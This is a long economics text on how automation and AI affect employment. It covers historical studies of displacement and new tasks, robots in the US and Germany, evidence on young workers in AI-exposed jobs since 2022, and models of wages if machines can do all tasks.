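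Rogerson also noted that the estimates leave out people's own decisions about work. Higher productivity raises wages, so an extra hour of work pays more, but people can also afford more leisure. If the two effects cancel out, total employment stays the same however fast productivity grows. For much of the twentieth century, productivity grew steadily in rich countries while the employment rate and the labour share changed little. A large effect on either since 1970 would then mean that new technology differed in kind from earlier technology.

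Many alternative calculations also found a fall in jobs within advancing industries. But total hours of work rose in nearly every country in the sample, so other industries must have added more work than the advancing ones lost. It is much harder to know how much of that added work came from productivity growth.

### Displacement and reinstatement since 1947

Total factor productivity mixes machines that take over tasks with inventions that give people new ones. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, tried to separate the two, using American industry data since 1947. They measured the demand for labour by the total pay of all workers per head of population. By definition,

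total pay per person = output per person × labour share.

Acemoglu and Restrepo then asked why the labour share changed. Workers may have moved between industries that pay different shares of their income to workers. Wages may also have risen relative to the cost of machinery, which changes the labour share even if people and machines keep doing the same tasks. They estimated both effects, subtracted them from the total change, and attributed the remainder to changes in how tasks were divided between people and machines.

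Suppose that rising wages should have increased an industry's labour share by 1 per cent, but it fell by 4 per cent. They count the remaining −5 per cent as displacement. If the labour share had instead risen by 3 per cent, they would count the remaining +2 per cent as reinstatement. They calculated this remainder for each industry over five-year periods and added up the negative and positive remainders separately. The table shows the results in per cent a year.

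| Change in labour demand per person | 1947–87 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in output per person | +2.4 | +1.54 |
| Displacement | −0.48 | −0.70 |
| Reinstatement | +0.47 | +0.35 |
| Displacement and reinstatement together | −0.01 | −0.35 |
| Growth in total pay per person, including smaller effects | +2.5 | +1.33 |

From 1947 to 1987, new tasks for workers almost exactly made up for those that machines took over, and total pay grew about as fast as output. Over the next thirty years, automation reduced labour demand almost half again as fast as before, while new tasks increased it a quarter more slowly. The gap between the two was 0.35 per cent a year, a cumulative loss of about a tenth of labour demand by 2017. It was widest in manufacturing.

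Total pay per person still grew after 1987 because output growth outweighed the loss of tasks. Pay growth slowed from 2.5 to 1.33 per cent a year, with slower output growth accounting for about 0.9 points of the slowdown and the worse balance of tasks for about 0.3. Acemoglu and Restrepo think the two are linked, because the worst technologies for workers are those only slightly better than the people they replace. A firm that installs such a machine dismisses workers but hardly lowers its costs, so its customers have little extra money to spend elsewhere.

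The figures for displacement and reinstatement depend on what the remainder contains. If a few large firms with low labour shares win customers from smaller rivals, the industry's labour share falls even if no machine has taken over a task. Acemoglu and Restrepo's method would count the resulting fall as displacement. Haltiwanger cited work by Autor and others which found that such shifts between firms explain most of the fall in labour shares within American industries. Weaker unions could have a similar effect.

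The method can also understate both displacement and reinstatement. If an insurer automates its claims department and creates an equal amount of work for data analysts in the same five years, its remainder is zero. Acemoglu and Restrepo checked their measure against other evidence and found that displacement was greater in industries that adopted more robots or had more routine jobs, and reinstatement was greater in industries with more new job titles. This suggests that the remainder includes changes in tasks, though perhaps not only those.

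### Detecting new kinds of work

Job titles give more direct evidence of new tasks. Orville and Wilbur Wright both listed their occupation as bicycle merchant in the 1900 census and as aeroplane inventor in the 1910 census. By 1950, "airplane designer" was common enough to have its own entry in the Census Bureau's index of occupations.

Census workers use this index, which contains about 35,000 titles, to sort the job descriptions that people write on their forms. When a title that fits no entry keeps appearing, managers decide whether to add it. In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) compared the editions from 1930 to 2018 to find the additions. They used software to match similar titles and checked the results by hand, discarding titles that only reworded an old one. For instance, "software applications developer" did not count as new because "software developer" was already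 there.

Technology produced some of the new titles, such as wind turbine technician and cybersecurity analyst. Others, such as tattooer (1950), conference planner (1990) and sommelier (2010), came from changes in taste and income. Many of these jobs existed before they were common enough to list, so a new title often means that an old activity has become a specialised occupation.

The study estimates that about 60 per cent of Americans employed in 2018 had jobs with titles added since 1940. The share was 74 per cent among professionals and 46 per cent among production workers. The Census Bureau does not publish how many people hold each title, so Autor and colleagues assumed that workers were spread evenly across the titles in an occupation. If 60 of an occupation's 100 titles were new, they counted 60 per cent of its workers as doing new work. But a new title may cover far fewer people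 than an old one, just as there are far fewer sommeliers than waiters. The 1940 census allows a check on this assumption. Occupations with more new titles did have more people in new work, but the number rose less than the method assumes.

The Bureau rarely removes old titles from the index, so it cannot be used to measure how much work disappeared. The figure of 60 per cent therefore counts only new work and does not show that it kept pace with the work people lost. From 1940 to 1980, new work often appeared in factory and office jobs with middling pay. After 1980, graduates found it mostly in the professions, while people without degrees found it mostly in low-paid personal and health services.

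Autor and colleagues studied where new work comes from by comparing the text of American patents since 1920 with descriptions of occupations. If a patent resembled the tasks workers performed, they classed it as automation. For example, a 1976 patent for a mail-processing machine matched the work of mail handlers. If a patent resembled what an occupation produced, they classed it as augmentation, meaning that it could make that output better or more varied. A 1999 patent for strengthening fingernails, for instance, matched the occupation that includes nail technicians. A patent could fall into both classes or neither.

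Occupations with more augmentation patents gained more new titles and more jobs, while those with more automation patents gained no extra titles and lost jobs. Because growing occupations might attract inventors, the economists also used only the patents they could predict from breakthroughs two decades earlier, and the results held. Demand also affected new titles, which appeared more slowly in occupations exposed to Chinese imports and faster where an ageing or growing population needed more of a service.

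Job losses from automation patents were larger after 1980, but job gains from augmentation patents were not. This result does not rely on the labour share, so it gives separate support to Acemoglu and Restrepo's finding that displacement grew and reinstatement weakened. However, Autor and colleagues warn that their patent measures are too rough to settle whether the balance changed.

### Robots in the United States and Germany

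Industrial robots are a narrower and clearer case of automation than productivity growth. The International Federation of Robotics counts a machine as a robot only if it works without an operator and can be reprogrammed for different tasks, such as welding, painting or packing, so it does not count lifts.

In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Acemoglu and Restrepo compared American commuting zones between 1990 and 2007. There were no counts of robots by zone, so they estimated the number from each zone's mix of industries, as Autor, Dorn and Hanson had done with Chinese imports. They found that one more robot per thousand workers lowered a zone's employment rate by about 0.4 percentage points relative to other zones. After allowing for the benefit to other zones of trade in cheaper goods, they estimated that it lowered the national employment rate by 0.2 points and wages by 0.42 per cent.

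*The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) applied the same method to 402 German counties from 1994 to 2014. Germany had many more robots per worker than the United States, but the same exposure to robots reduced factory employment by only about half as much. New service jobs, especially in business services, fully made up for the loss. *German Robots*, an earlier version of the study, found that each robot removed two factory jobs. The total was about 275,000 jobs, almost a quarter of the fall in German manufacturing employment over the period.

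German social security records follow individuals from job to job, so the economists could see who bore the loss. Factory workers in the places most exposed to robots were more likely than others to stay with their employer. Many moved to new tasks in the same plant, often better paid and less routine. The factories cut jobs by hiring fewer young people, who started work in services instead. More young people also chose university over vocational training.

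Average earnings hardly changed, but similar workers fared very differently. Workers whose plants kept them on earned more, while those who had to change plant or industry, or leave manufacturing, lost a significant part of their earnings and did not easily recover it. The earlier version found instead that workers who kept their jobs accepted lower wages in return for the added security. It also found that robots raised output per worker but not wages, so the labour share fell, as Autor and Salomons would predict.

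Labour market institutions probably explain part of the difference between Germany and the United States. Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2018), in *Adjusting to Robots*, point to retraining within German firms and to laws that make dismissal costly. American firms could dismiss workers more easily, as their behaviour in recessions also suggests. Within Germany, factory job losses were concentrated in areas where unions were weak, which supports the view that institutions mattered, although those areas may differ in other ways.

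But Europe as a whole did not clearly do better than the United States. One study that Autor and Salomons cite applied the American method to several European Union countries and found that robots reduced employment there too, though not wages. Graetz and Michaels compared industries in several countries and found no measurable effect of robots on total hours worked. Industry comparisons and area comparisons can disagree because each misses jobs that appear outside the industries or areas it compares. The area studies also estimate robot numbers from industry, so they can't distinguish a factory that bought no robots from a heavily automated one in the same industry.

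The American robot result is also compatible with Autor and Salomons's estimate that productivity growth added jobs. Robots mostly take over tasks, and before 2007 manufacturers used them mainly in a few industries, above all car making. Total factor productivity also includes better products, better organisation and advances in telecommunications and transport, which did more to help other industries grow. Autor and Salomons say their method cannot separate automation from these other sources of growth, or show whether robots and AI affect workers differently from earlier technology.

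## What AI has done to employment since 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers questions and writes text and computer code, in November 2022. Economists have since been trying to measure how this kind of AI affects jobs as it spreads. They have found no fall in total employment that they can trace to AI. Young people are finding fewer jobs in occupations where AI can do much of the work, but economists disagree about how much of this decline AI has caused.

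### Young workers in American payroll records

The most detailed figures come from ADP, a payroll company whose clients have more than 26 million American employees. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed full-time workers at firms that used ADP continuously from January 2021 to June 2026. The sample includes 3.5 to 5 million people each month.

The economists ranked occupations by AI exposure and split them into five groups, using ratings that Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024. The ratings estimate how many of an occupation's tasks a large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots, could take over or speed up. Software developers and customer service representatives are in the most exposed group, and home health aides are in one of the two least exposed. The ratings don't measure whether a particular employer uses AI.

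Employment at these firms rose by about 6 per cent between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed group. Among workers aged 22 to 25, it fell by 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and rose by 10 per cent in the other three. If the exposed jobs had kept pace, every 100 of them would have become 110. Instead they became 89, and

89 ÷ 110 ≈ 0.81,

so employment of young workers in exposed jobs was 19 per cent below where it would have been. The same calculation gave 15 per cent in July 2025. The 19 per cent is a shortfall against other young workers, while the number of exposed jobs actually fell by 11 per cent. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. In the two most exposed groups, employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10 per cent.

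Total employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by only about 2 per cent, because growth in occupations less exposed to AI made up for most of the loss in more exposed ones. Similarly, when dial telephones eliminated operators' jobs, young women went into office and restaurant work. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, which updates the payroll results monthly, shows that by October 2026 employment of home health aides had grown fastest among the youngest workers.

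Employers reduced youth employment by hiring fewer young people. Since 2022, workers of all ages have become less likely to leave or lose a job. Among young workers, the drop in departures was no smaller in highly exposed occupations than in those with little exposure, so dismissals cannot explain the employment gap between the two groups. German factories that installed robots also kept their existing workers and took on fewer young ones.

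The losses were largest where people hand whole tasks to AI. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, publishes data on whether users delegate a task or work through it with the model. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations one standard deviation higher in delegation. This link weakened steadily with age. Working jointly with AI was not linked to slower growth for young workers, and was linked to slightly faster growth for workers over 40. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces textbook knowledge more easily than knowledge gained from experience, which would make new graduates the easiest workers to replace. Like the automation patents that Autor and colleagues studied, AI seems to reduce employment mainly where it takes over tasks.

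Young women are more likely than young men to work in the occupations most exposed to AI. Since ChatGPT appeared, employment in those occupations has fallen by 4.5 per cent a year for women aged 22 to 25 and by 2.5 per cent a year for men of the same age. But young women's employment has also grown more slowly than young men's in the least exposed occupations, so the Stanford Digital Economy Lab attributes most of the AI-related difference to the different jobs women and men hold.

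### Whether AI caused the gap

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen call their results descriptive and do not claim to have measured what AI caused. Employment trends in exposed occupations already differed before ChatGPT. Early in the pandemic, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed, peaking in mid-2020. This relative employment has since fallen by about 30 points, of which about 13 reversed the pandemic rise and the other 17 took it below its 2018 and 2019 level. The pandemic rise had already been reversed by late 2022, so a simple return to pre-pandemic levels would have ended then.

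Exposed occupations also differ from others in ways that could affect hiring. Most need a degree, many can be done from home, and some may be sensitive to interest rates. The table shows Brynjolfsson and colleagues' estimates of the fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations, relative to the least exposed fifth, from November 2022 to June 2026. The 95 per cent ranges are calculated from the estimates' standard errors.

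| Differences between occupations taken into account | Gap (percentage points) | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8.0 | −19 to +3 |

Adjusting for interest rates makes almost no difference to the gap and adjusting for remote work makes little, but adjusting for education halves it. Something else may have hurt young graduates, such as the loss of schooling during the pandemic. AI may also be best at the work people learn to do at college, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's own effect. Graduates make up no more than 35 per cent of workers in any of the least exposed occupations, so the data cannot easily separate the two explanations. One result that favours AI as the cause is that,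 among occupations with few graduates, where pandemic damage to college education should matter least, young people's jobs still declined in the most exposed and grew in the least exposed.

ADP's customers do not represent the whole economy either. The sample has too many large firms and manufacturers, and too few shops and restaurants. The American Community Survey, a large Census Bureau survey, shows a gap of 2.2 points between 2022 and 2024, compared with 13.2 points in the payroll data, and the survey estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero. The two sources nearly agree in professional, information and financial services, at 21 points in the survey and 23 in the payrolls. They disagree most in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows that young workers in exposed occupations gained 24.5 points on those in less exposed ones. Changes in how the Census Bureau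 weights the survey explain some of the disagreement. The evidence of a gap is therefore good for private office work, but 19 per cent probably overstates the gap for the whole country.

The timing suggests that AI did not start the decline in exposed jobs. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review by three economists at the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, describes two papers which found that hiring in exposed occupations began to fall between those dates. Firms had also hired too many people during the pandemic, and the AI of 2022 could do little office work unaided. With the fullest set of controls, the decline in the payroll data becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab thinks other factors probably drove the earlier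 decline. But the gap has kept widening since then, even as interest rates stopped rising and then fell. It was also widest in the states where people use Claude most. AI is a more plausible cause of the later decline than of the earlier one.

### Firms that use AI and firms that don't

Another way to test for an effect of AI is to compare employers that have adopted it with those that have not. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) did this for Denmark in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces in eleven highly exposed occupations, including accountants, journalists, software developers and teachers. Statistics Denmark matched the answers to official records of pay and hours. Humlum and Vestergaard then compared the pay and hours of workers who used chatbots with those of similar workers who did not, before and after ChatGPT appeared.

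The average effect of chatbots on pay and hours in Denmark was close to zero, and the estimates rule out anything larger than 2 per cent. This held even for people who used chatbots daily or said they saved a lot of time. Young people's employment in exposed occupations had declined in Denmark too, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at those that did not. That counts against AI as the cause of the Danish decline, at least up to the end of 2024, when the records stop. The comparison would miss an effect that reached all firms, for example if firms without AI also put off hiring because they expected to use it soon.

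Seyed Mahdi Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger found the opposite in the United States. They found that firms adopting AI cut junior employment sharply relative to other firms, while senior employment hardly changed, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026). They used online CVs and job advertisements, which measure adoption and employment less directly than the Danish surveys and tax records.

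In Denmark, chatbots had changed the work people did. About 8 per cent of users had taken on new tasks because of the technology where employers did nothing to promote it, compared with about 17 per cent where employers encouraged its use. The tasks included checking AI's output and writing rules for its use. Most users (85 per cent) spent the time they saved on other parts of their job. The new tasks look like the early stage of reinstatement, though Humlum and Vestergaard cannot show how many jobs they will support. Chatbot users were also more likely to have changed occupation. The earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers, but there were too few of them to raise the average.

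A study of company spending by Ara Kharazian, Lisa Simon and Ryan Stevens, cited by SIEPR, found that firms' employment rose by 10 per cent in the two years after they bought AI tools for business. The firms that spent most per employee accounted for the gain. Cotton mills also added workers as their machines improved. However, firms that are already growing may be the most likely to buy AI, and some of their new business may come from rivals who then need fewer workers. Haltiwanger raised the same problem about shifts between firms in the debate over labour's share of income.

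*Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) uses data on firms' spending to estimate how much AI replaces labour. For each dollar of labour spending they replaced, the firms most exposed to AI spent about 3 cents on AI. A firm can keep the other 97 cents, pass them on to customers or spend them on something else. The estimate cannot show whether total employment falls, because it does not follow that money to the businesses where people spend it.

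Broader surveys also find little effect on the total number of jobs. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, the Budget Lab at Yale University found little relationship between AI exposure and changes in employment in the official household survey, and a 2026 follow-up that allowed for other differences between occupations reached the same result. SIEPR calculates that unemployment has risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points among the most exposed fifth of workers and by 0.85 points among the least exposed. In a Census Bureau survey, only 5 per cent of firms reported that AI had changed their employment, with as many gains as losses. Such surveys can easily miss a change among the youngest workers, who held 7.4 per cent of the jobs in the payroll sample.

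### Graduates who start lower down

Studies of new graduates help to reconcile these results. Unemployment among recent American graduates reached 5.6 per cent in early 2026, 1.6 points higher than three years earlier, according to SIEPR. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, studied June, July and August 2026, when many graduates were looking for their first job. They found no jump in unemployment compared with earlier summers, and no significant rise compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. Because some graduates may have given up looking, Fairlie and Wu also counted those who said they wanted a job but were not searching. Including them added nearly two points to the unemployment rate, but there was still no significant rise in 2026.

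The Census Bureau paper *Graduating into Disruption* (2026) compares graduates by what they studied. Those with the degrees most exposed to AI were 5 percentage points less likely to be employed at first, and earned 13 per cent less, partly because some took jobs in lower-paying sectors. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a shop counts as employed, so the unemployment rate can understate the harm. The two papers also measure different groups, and a fall among graduates in a few subjects can be hidden in the average for all graduates.

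The dial telephone also moved some teenagers into lower-paid restaurant work, but the loss for graduates with AI-exposed degrees is larger. Whether the graduates' loss lasts depends on their moving into better jobs, and the oldest of them have had less than four years to do so.

### Output, jobs and pay in late 2026

American output grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, Axios reported in November, but employers were adding few workers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 6,000 fewer payroll jobs in November than in October, after an average gain of 67,000 a month over the previous year. Unemployment was 4.0 per cent.

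Rapid growth with almost no new jobs looks like the jobless recoveries after 1991 and 2001. But in those years unemployed people could not find work, whereas now fewer people are looking for it. The labour force shrank by about a million in the year to November 2026. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, quotes economists who read the figures differently. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics thinks the economy is close to full employment and firms cannot add jobs because few people are available. Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union calls it a "low hire, low fire" economy with little movement between jobs.

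If employers were mainly short of workers, they should have been raising wages to compete for them. Instead, hourly pay rose by 3.0 per cent over the year while prices rose by about 3.7 per cent. That suggests that demand for workers is weak as well as supply. The official unemployment rate may also give too good an impression. If the share of adults in the labour force had stayed at its level of a year earlier, 62.5 per cent, there would have been about 1.9 million more people in it. If none of them had found a job, unemployment would have been about

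(6.9 + 1.9) ÷ 172.4 ≈ 5.1 per cent.

This is an upper limit, since some would have found work, and it does not show that AI drove anyone out of the labour force. Only 328,000 people told the Bureau's interviewers that they had stopped looking because they believed there were no jobs for them. People can leave the labour force for other reasons when work disappears, as British coal miners did when they moved on to sickness benefits. But the share of adults in the labour force has hardly changed since January, which does not look like the effect of a technology spreading month by month.

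Workers' share of income is also low. Pay and benefits made up 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income in the third quarter, and the International Business Times reported in December that 2026 was on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. This measure leaves out the earnings of the self-employed, so it is lower than the labour shares that Autor and Salomons used. Capital's share of income was rising long before ChatGPT. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab treats the rise as one of twelve possible signs that AI is transforming the economy. In May 2026 it found strong evidence in two of the twelve, mild evidence in three and none in seven. Growth in total factor productivity was among the signs that had not changed. A falling labour share without faster productivity growth looks more like the years after 2000 than a new effect of AI.

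The table shows where employers were adding and cutting jobs in November, using figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics and Rainey.

| Sector | Change in jobs, November 2026 | Longer trend |
|---|---|---|
| Health care | +17,000 | +30,000 a month over the previous year |
| Manufacturing | +13,000 | +117,000 since December 2025 |
| Construction | +8,000 | – |
| Financial activities | −5,000 | −129,000 since May 2025 |
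| Retail trade | −6,000 | – |
| Government | −12,000 | – |
| Transport and warehousing | −13,000 | – |
| Leisure and hospitality | −31,000 | – |

The monthly changes are small compared with the revisions. The Bureau first reported 60,000 new jobs for September and later cut the figure to 3,000. The longer trends are more reliable. Health care accounted for nearly half of all job growth in the year before November, and much of its work is in-person care. The growth in manufacturing and construction comes partly from investment in AI, such as factories for computer chips. Finance has lost jobs and much of its work is exposed to AI, though high interest rates or earlier overstaffing could also have caused the losses. So far, the growing sectors are mostly those where AI does the least work. Services grew in a similar way, taking in workers from farms and factories while machines did little to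 replace people in services.

### Software as a test of demand

When a product gets cheaper, its industry adds jobs only if people buy enough more of it, as they did with cotton cloth in the nineteenth century. Software is an early test of AI's effect because programmers adopted it quickly and some of their output is visible. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and downloads did not rise to match, MIT Sloan reported in September 2026.

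At the largest effect they found, developers wrote 2.8 times as much code for 1.3 times as many releases, so each release took about

2.8 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 2.2

times as much coding activity as before. Either much of the extra code added little, or other steps held releases back. Somebody still has to decide what to build, check the code and persuade people to use the product. If those steps set the pace, developers' real productivity has risen by much less than the amount of code suggests, and AI threatens fewer of their jobs. The weak growth in downloads is less encouraging, since it suggests that people did not want much more of this software. Yet releases and downloads are imperfect measures of demand. A bank that writes programs for its own staff may publish nothing, and an improved product may keep the same number of users.

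Employment figures show that demand for software has grown enough to keep experienced developers in work. SIEPR reports that jobs in coding-heavy occupations are still increasing, though more slowly than before, and that job advertisements for developers have grown faster over the past year than those for other occupations. In the payroll data, employment has risen among developers over 35 but fallen steeply among those aged 22 to 25. Bessen's rough estimate that demand for software is elastic fits the rise among older developers. Growing demand doesn't help young developers if firms can meet it without new recruits.

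The experienced developers are in a similar position to the handloom weavers of the 1790s, whose pay rose after machines made yarn cheap. AI has made code cheap to produce, and people still turn it into working products. The weavers' good years ended when power looms took over weaving too.

### Why a few years of growth cannot settle it

AI has spread quickly, but only about 20 per cent of American firms use it, by the Census Bureau's count, and usually for only a few kinds of work. Findings about its effects on employment depend on how economists measure which jobs are exposed to it. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* points out that several clerical occupations rank high for how much of their work AI could do but low for how much people use it. All the rankings leave out any new occupations that AI creates, because economists built them from lists of existing jobs.

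In the three years after ChatGPT appeared, the mix of occupations changed at about the same pace as it did after office computers arrived in 1984 and the commercial internet in 1996. Between 2019 and 2024 it changed faster than in several earlier decades, but more slowly than in the 1910s, 1940s and 1950s, when people were leaving the farms. Brookings takes this to suggest that past transitions may still be a guide. The pace so far is weak evidence about the future, because computers had their largest effects on routine office jobs after 2000, in recessions.

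The economy has grown since 2022. If American firms again wait for a recession to cut jobs, as they did in 2001 and 2009, the number of jobs AI has already made unnecessary will become clear only in the next one, and present figures understate the loss. If the new tasks that Danish workers reported grow into jobs, present figures may overstate the loss.

The cause of the gap among young workers should become clearer within a few years. If lost schooling in the pandemic caused it, the gap will follow the affected graduates as they age, and later graduates will find jobs more easily. If AI caused it, each new group of graduates will have the same difficulty, and the gap should spread to older workers as AI improves. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab already finds a weaker version of the pattern among workers up to age 34, but this fits either explanation because pandemic graduates are now reaching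 their late twenties.

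## Whether AI leaves people any work to move to

In late 2026 American employers were still adding jobs in health care, where AI does little of the work. People who lost work in earlier shifts, or more often their children, also ended up in jobs that machines could not do. These included weaving after machines took over spinning, assembling cars after tractors replaced farm workers, and taking down doctors' notes after dial telephones replaced operators.

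Economists disagree about whether AI will leave people any jobs to move to. Some expect machines to match every ability that employers pay for. Others think that jobs are harder to break into separate tasks than forecasts assume, that customers will pay for human company, or that new kinds of work will appear as they have in the past.

### Leontief's horses

The economist Wassily Leontief compared workers with horses. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee note in *Labor in the Second Machine Age* that the number of American horses and mules grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, even as railways replaced stagecoaches and the telegraph replaced the Pony Express. Then engines spread to roads and farms. The horse population fell by 85 per cent between 1910 and 1960, according to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*.

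Leontief (1983) predicted in *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* that people would lose their place as the most important factor in production in the same way. He had also used horses in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979) to criticise output per worker, the usual measure of labour productivity. Suppose farms harvest 1,000 tons every year while tractors replace 90 of their 100 horses. The harvest per horse rises from 10 tons to 100, although horses do less of the work. Rising output per worker is equally poor evidence that workers are becoming more valuable.

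Leontief's forecast seemed to be coming true in 1982, when American unemployment passed 10 per cent after rising from one recession to the next. But Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016) lists several later periods when it was 5.5 per cent or lower, as it was again in late 2026. Leontief was wrong about the computers of his own day, but he may not be wrong about AI, because the number of horses also grew for sixty years before the engine arrived.

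Economists often answer fears that AI will leave people without work by pointing to the "lump of labour fallacy", the mistake of thinking that there is a fixed amount of work to do. Brynjolfsson and McAfee describe how widely economists accept this answer. It is correct about work in general, but people may not be the ones who do the added work. The amount of hauling grew enormously after 1910, for example, but lorries did it instead of horses.

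Engines replaced horses because farmers and carriers wanted horses for little except pulling and carrying, and engines came to do both for less than a horse cost to keep. People who lost heavy manual work could offer other things, such as literacy, judgement or company. People can also own machines and vote, which horses could not, but owning machines gives them an income, not a job. Whether AI replaces workers as engines replaced horses therefore depends on whether people keep some useful ability that machines lack or supply only at a higher cost.

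### One task that only people can do

A single ability of this kind can be enough. Suppose an economy makes one product, and each unit takes ten different one-hour tasks. A hundred people each work one hour a day. Without machines, they make 10 units a day, and each person earns a tenth of a unit a day.

Now suppose that machines can do nine of the tasks as fast as people can, and that there are 10,000 hours of machine time a day. Everyone moves to the tenth task, where their 100 hours are enough to make 100 units. Those units need only 900 hours of machine time. The other 9,100 machine hours are idle, so competition between machine owners pushes the price of machine time down to almost nothing, and nearly all the output goes to the workers.

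When machines can do the tenth task too, people and machines together spread 10,100 hours over all ten tasks and make 1,010 units. An hour of a person's work is now worth the same as an hour of machine time, a tenth of a unit.

| Tasks that machines can do | Units made | Pay per person (units) | Workers' share of output (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.1 | 100 |
| Nine of ten | 100 | 1 | nearly 100 |
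| All ten | 1,010 | 0.1 | 1 |

Automating the first nine tasks raises pay tenfold, but automating the last one cuts pay by 90 per cent while raising output another tenfold. Doubling the number of machines after that would double output without changing pay. The example is extreme because more of one task cannot make up for less of another, and because all the machines arrive at once.

### Korinek and Suh's race between automation and investment

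Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, thinks AI could reverse what the Industrial Revolution did for workers. For about two hundred years, labour has been scarce compared with machinery, which has kept wages high. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models how that scarcity could end. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do every task people can do.

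They split all work into very small tasks and rank these by complexity, measured as the amount of computing a machine needs to do the task. Machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and that level rises steadily as computers improve. People can do any task. The tasks depend on one another, as in the ten-task example, but more of one can partly make up for less of another.

Automation then affects wages in two ways. It raises output, because plentiful machines take over work that scarce people were doing. It also crowds people into the tasks that remain, so that each extra worker there adds less. Let *a* be the share of tasks that machines can do. Suppose there are ten units of machinery for each worker, and each unit can do as much as one person. With the elasticity of substitution between tasks that Korinek and Suh use in most of their simulations (0.5), their formulas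 become

output per worker = 1 ÷ (a² ÷ 10 + (1 − a)²)

wage = (output per worker × (1 − a))².

| Share of tasks automated (per cent) | Output per worker | Wage | Workers' share of income (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| 50 | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91 |
| 70 | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65 |
| 80 | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38 |
| 90 | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11 |
| 91 or more | 11.0 | 1 | 9 |

The wage peaks when machines can do about 70 per cent of tasks, then falls. At 91 per cent, labour is no longer scarce, and a person earns only what a unit of machinery earns. In general, this point comes when the automated share of tasks reaches K ÷ (K + L), where K is the amount of machinery and L the number of workers, so adding machinery postpones it. Wages therefore depend on how fast investment, which raises them, grows relative to automation, which eventually lowers them.

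Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios for how quickly machines take over work. In the one closest to the past, machines take over 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, so some tasks are always left, and output and wages both grow by roughly 2 per cent a year. If machines can do every task within 20 years, wages grow a little and then collapse before automation is complete. If that takes 5 years, wages collapse after about 3. In the last scenario, AI quickly automates a large share of work but a long tail of harder tasks remains. Wages collapse, then start to recover around year 9, once investment has caught up with automation.

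These futures differ mainly in whether they assume a limit on how complex human tasks can be. Korinek and Suh justify a limit by pointing out that the brain has finite computing power. There could be no limit if society chose to keep some work for people, such as judging or making laws. But even an endless supply of human tasks does not guarantee rising wages, because machines may take them over faster than investment can grow.

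When Korinek and Suh add a resource that nobody can make more of, such as minerals, wages peak after about ten years even in the scenario most like the past. When they let AI speed up research, better technology can raise wages again after a collapse. Everyone in the model works at whatever wage the market offers, so it has no unemployment. In a real economy, many people would stop working before pay fell that far, so the collapse would appear partly as a falling employment rate.

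### Restrepo's limit on wages

Pascual Restrepo, who measured displacement and reinstatement with Daron Acemoglu, reaches a similar result by a different argument. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that computers could do any kind of work given enough computing power, and that computing power will keep growing without limit. He calls work "bottleneck" if the economy needs more of it to grow, such as producing energy or advancing science, and "supplementary" if the economy could grow without it, such as crafts or hospitality.

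Computers eventually do all bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them. If only people did it, it would hold back everything else, so it would be worth putting more and more computing into it. People may keep some supplementary work to themselves, but only because it is not worth using computing for. In both cases nobody will pay a worker more than the cost of the computing that would do the same job. If $5 of computing can do an hour of an accountant's work, accountants cannot earn more than $5 an hour. Total income keeps growing with the number of computers while pay does not, so workers' share of income falls towards zero.

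Some economists hope that comparative advantage will protect workers. David Ricardo showed that two countries can gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. By the same logic, AI systems would be used for their most valuable work, leaving the rest to people. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, discuss Restrepo's paper as a formal version of this idea, since using a computer for one thing means not using it for another.

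Restrepo agrees that people would still have useful work, as Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage implies. But the principle does not determine what that work pays. When one trading partner is large enough to produce everything, its costs determine the price. Computers could become that partner, because their supply can grow in a way that the supply of people cannot. People could therefore have jobs that pay too little to live on.

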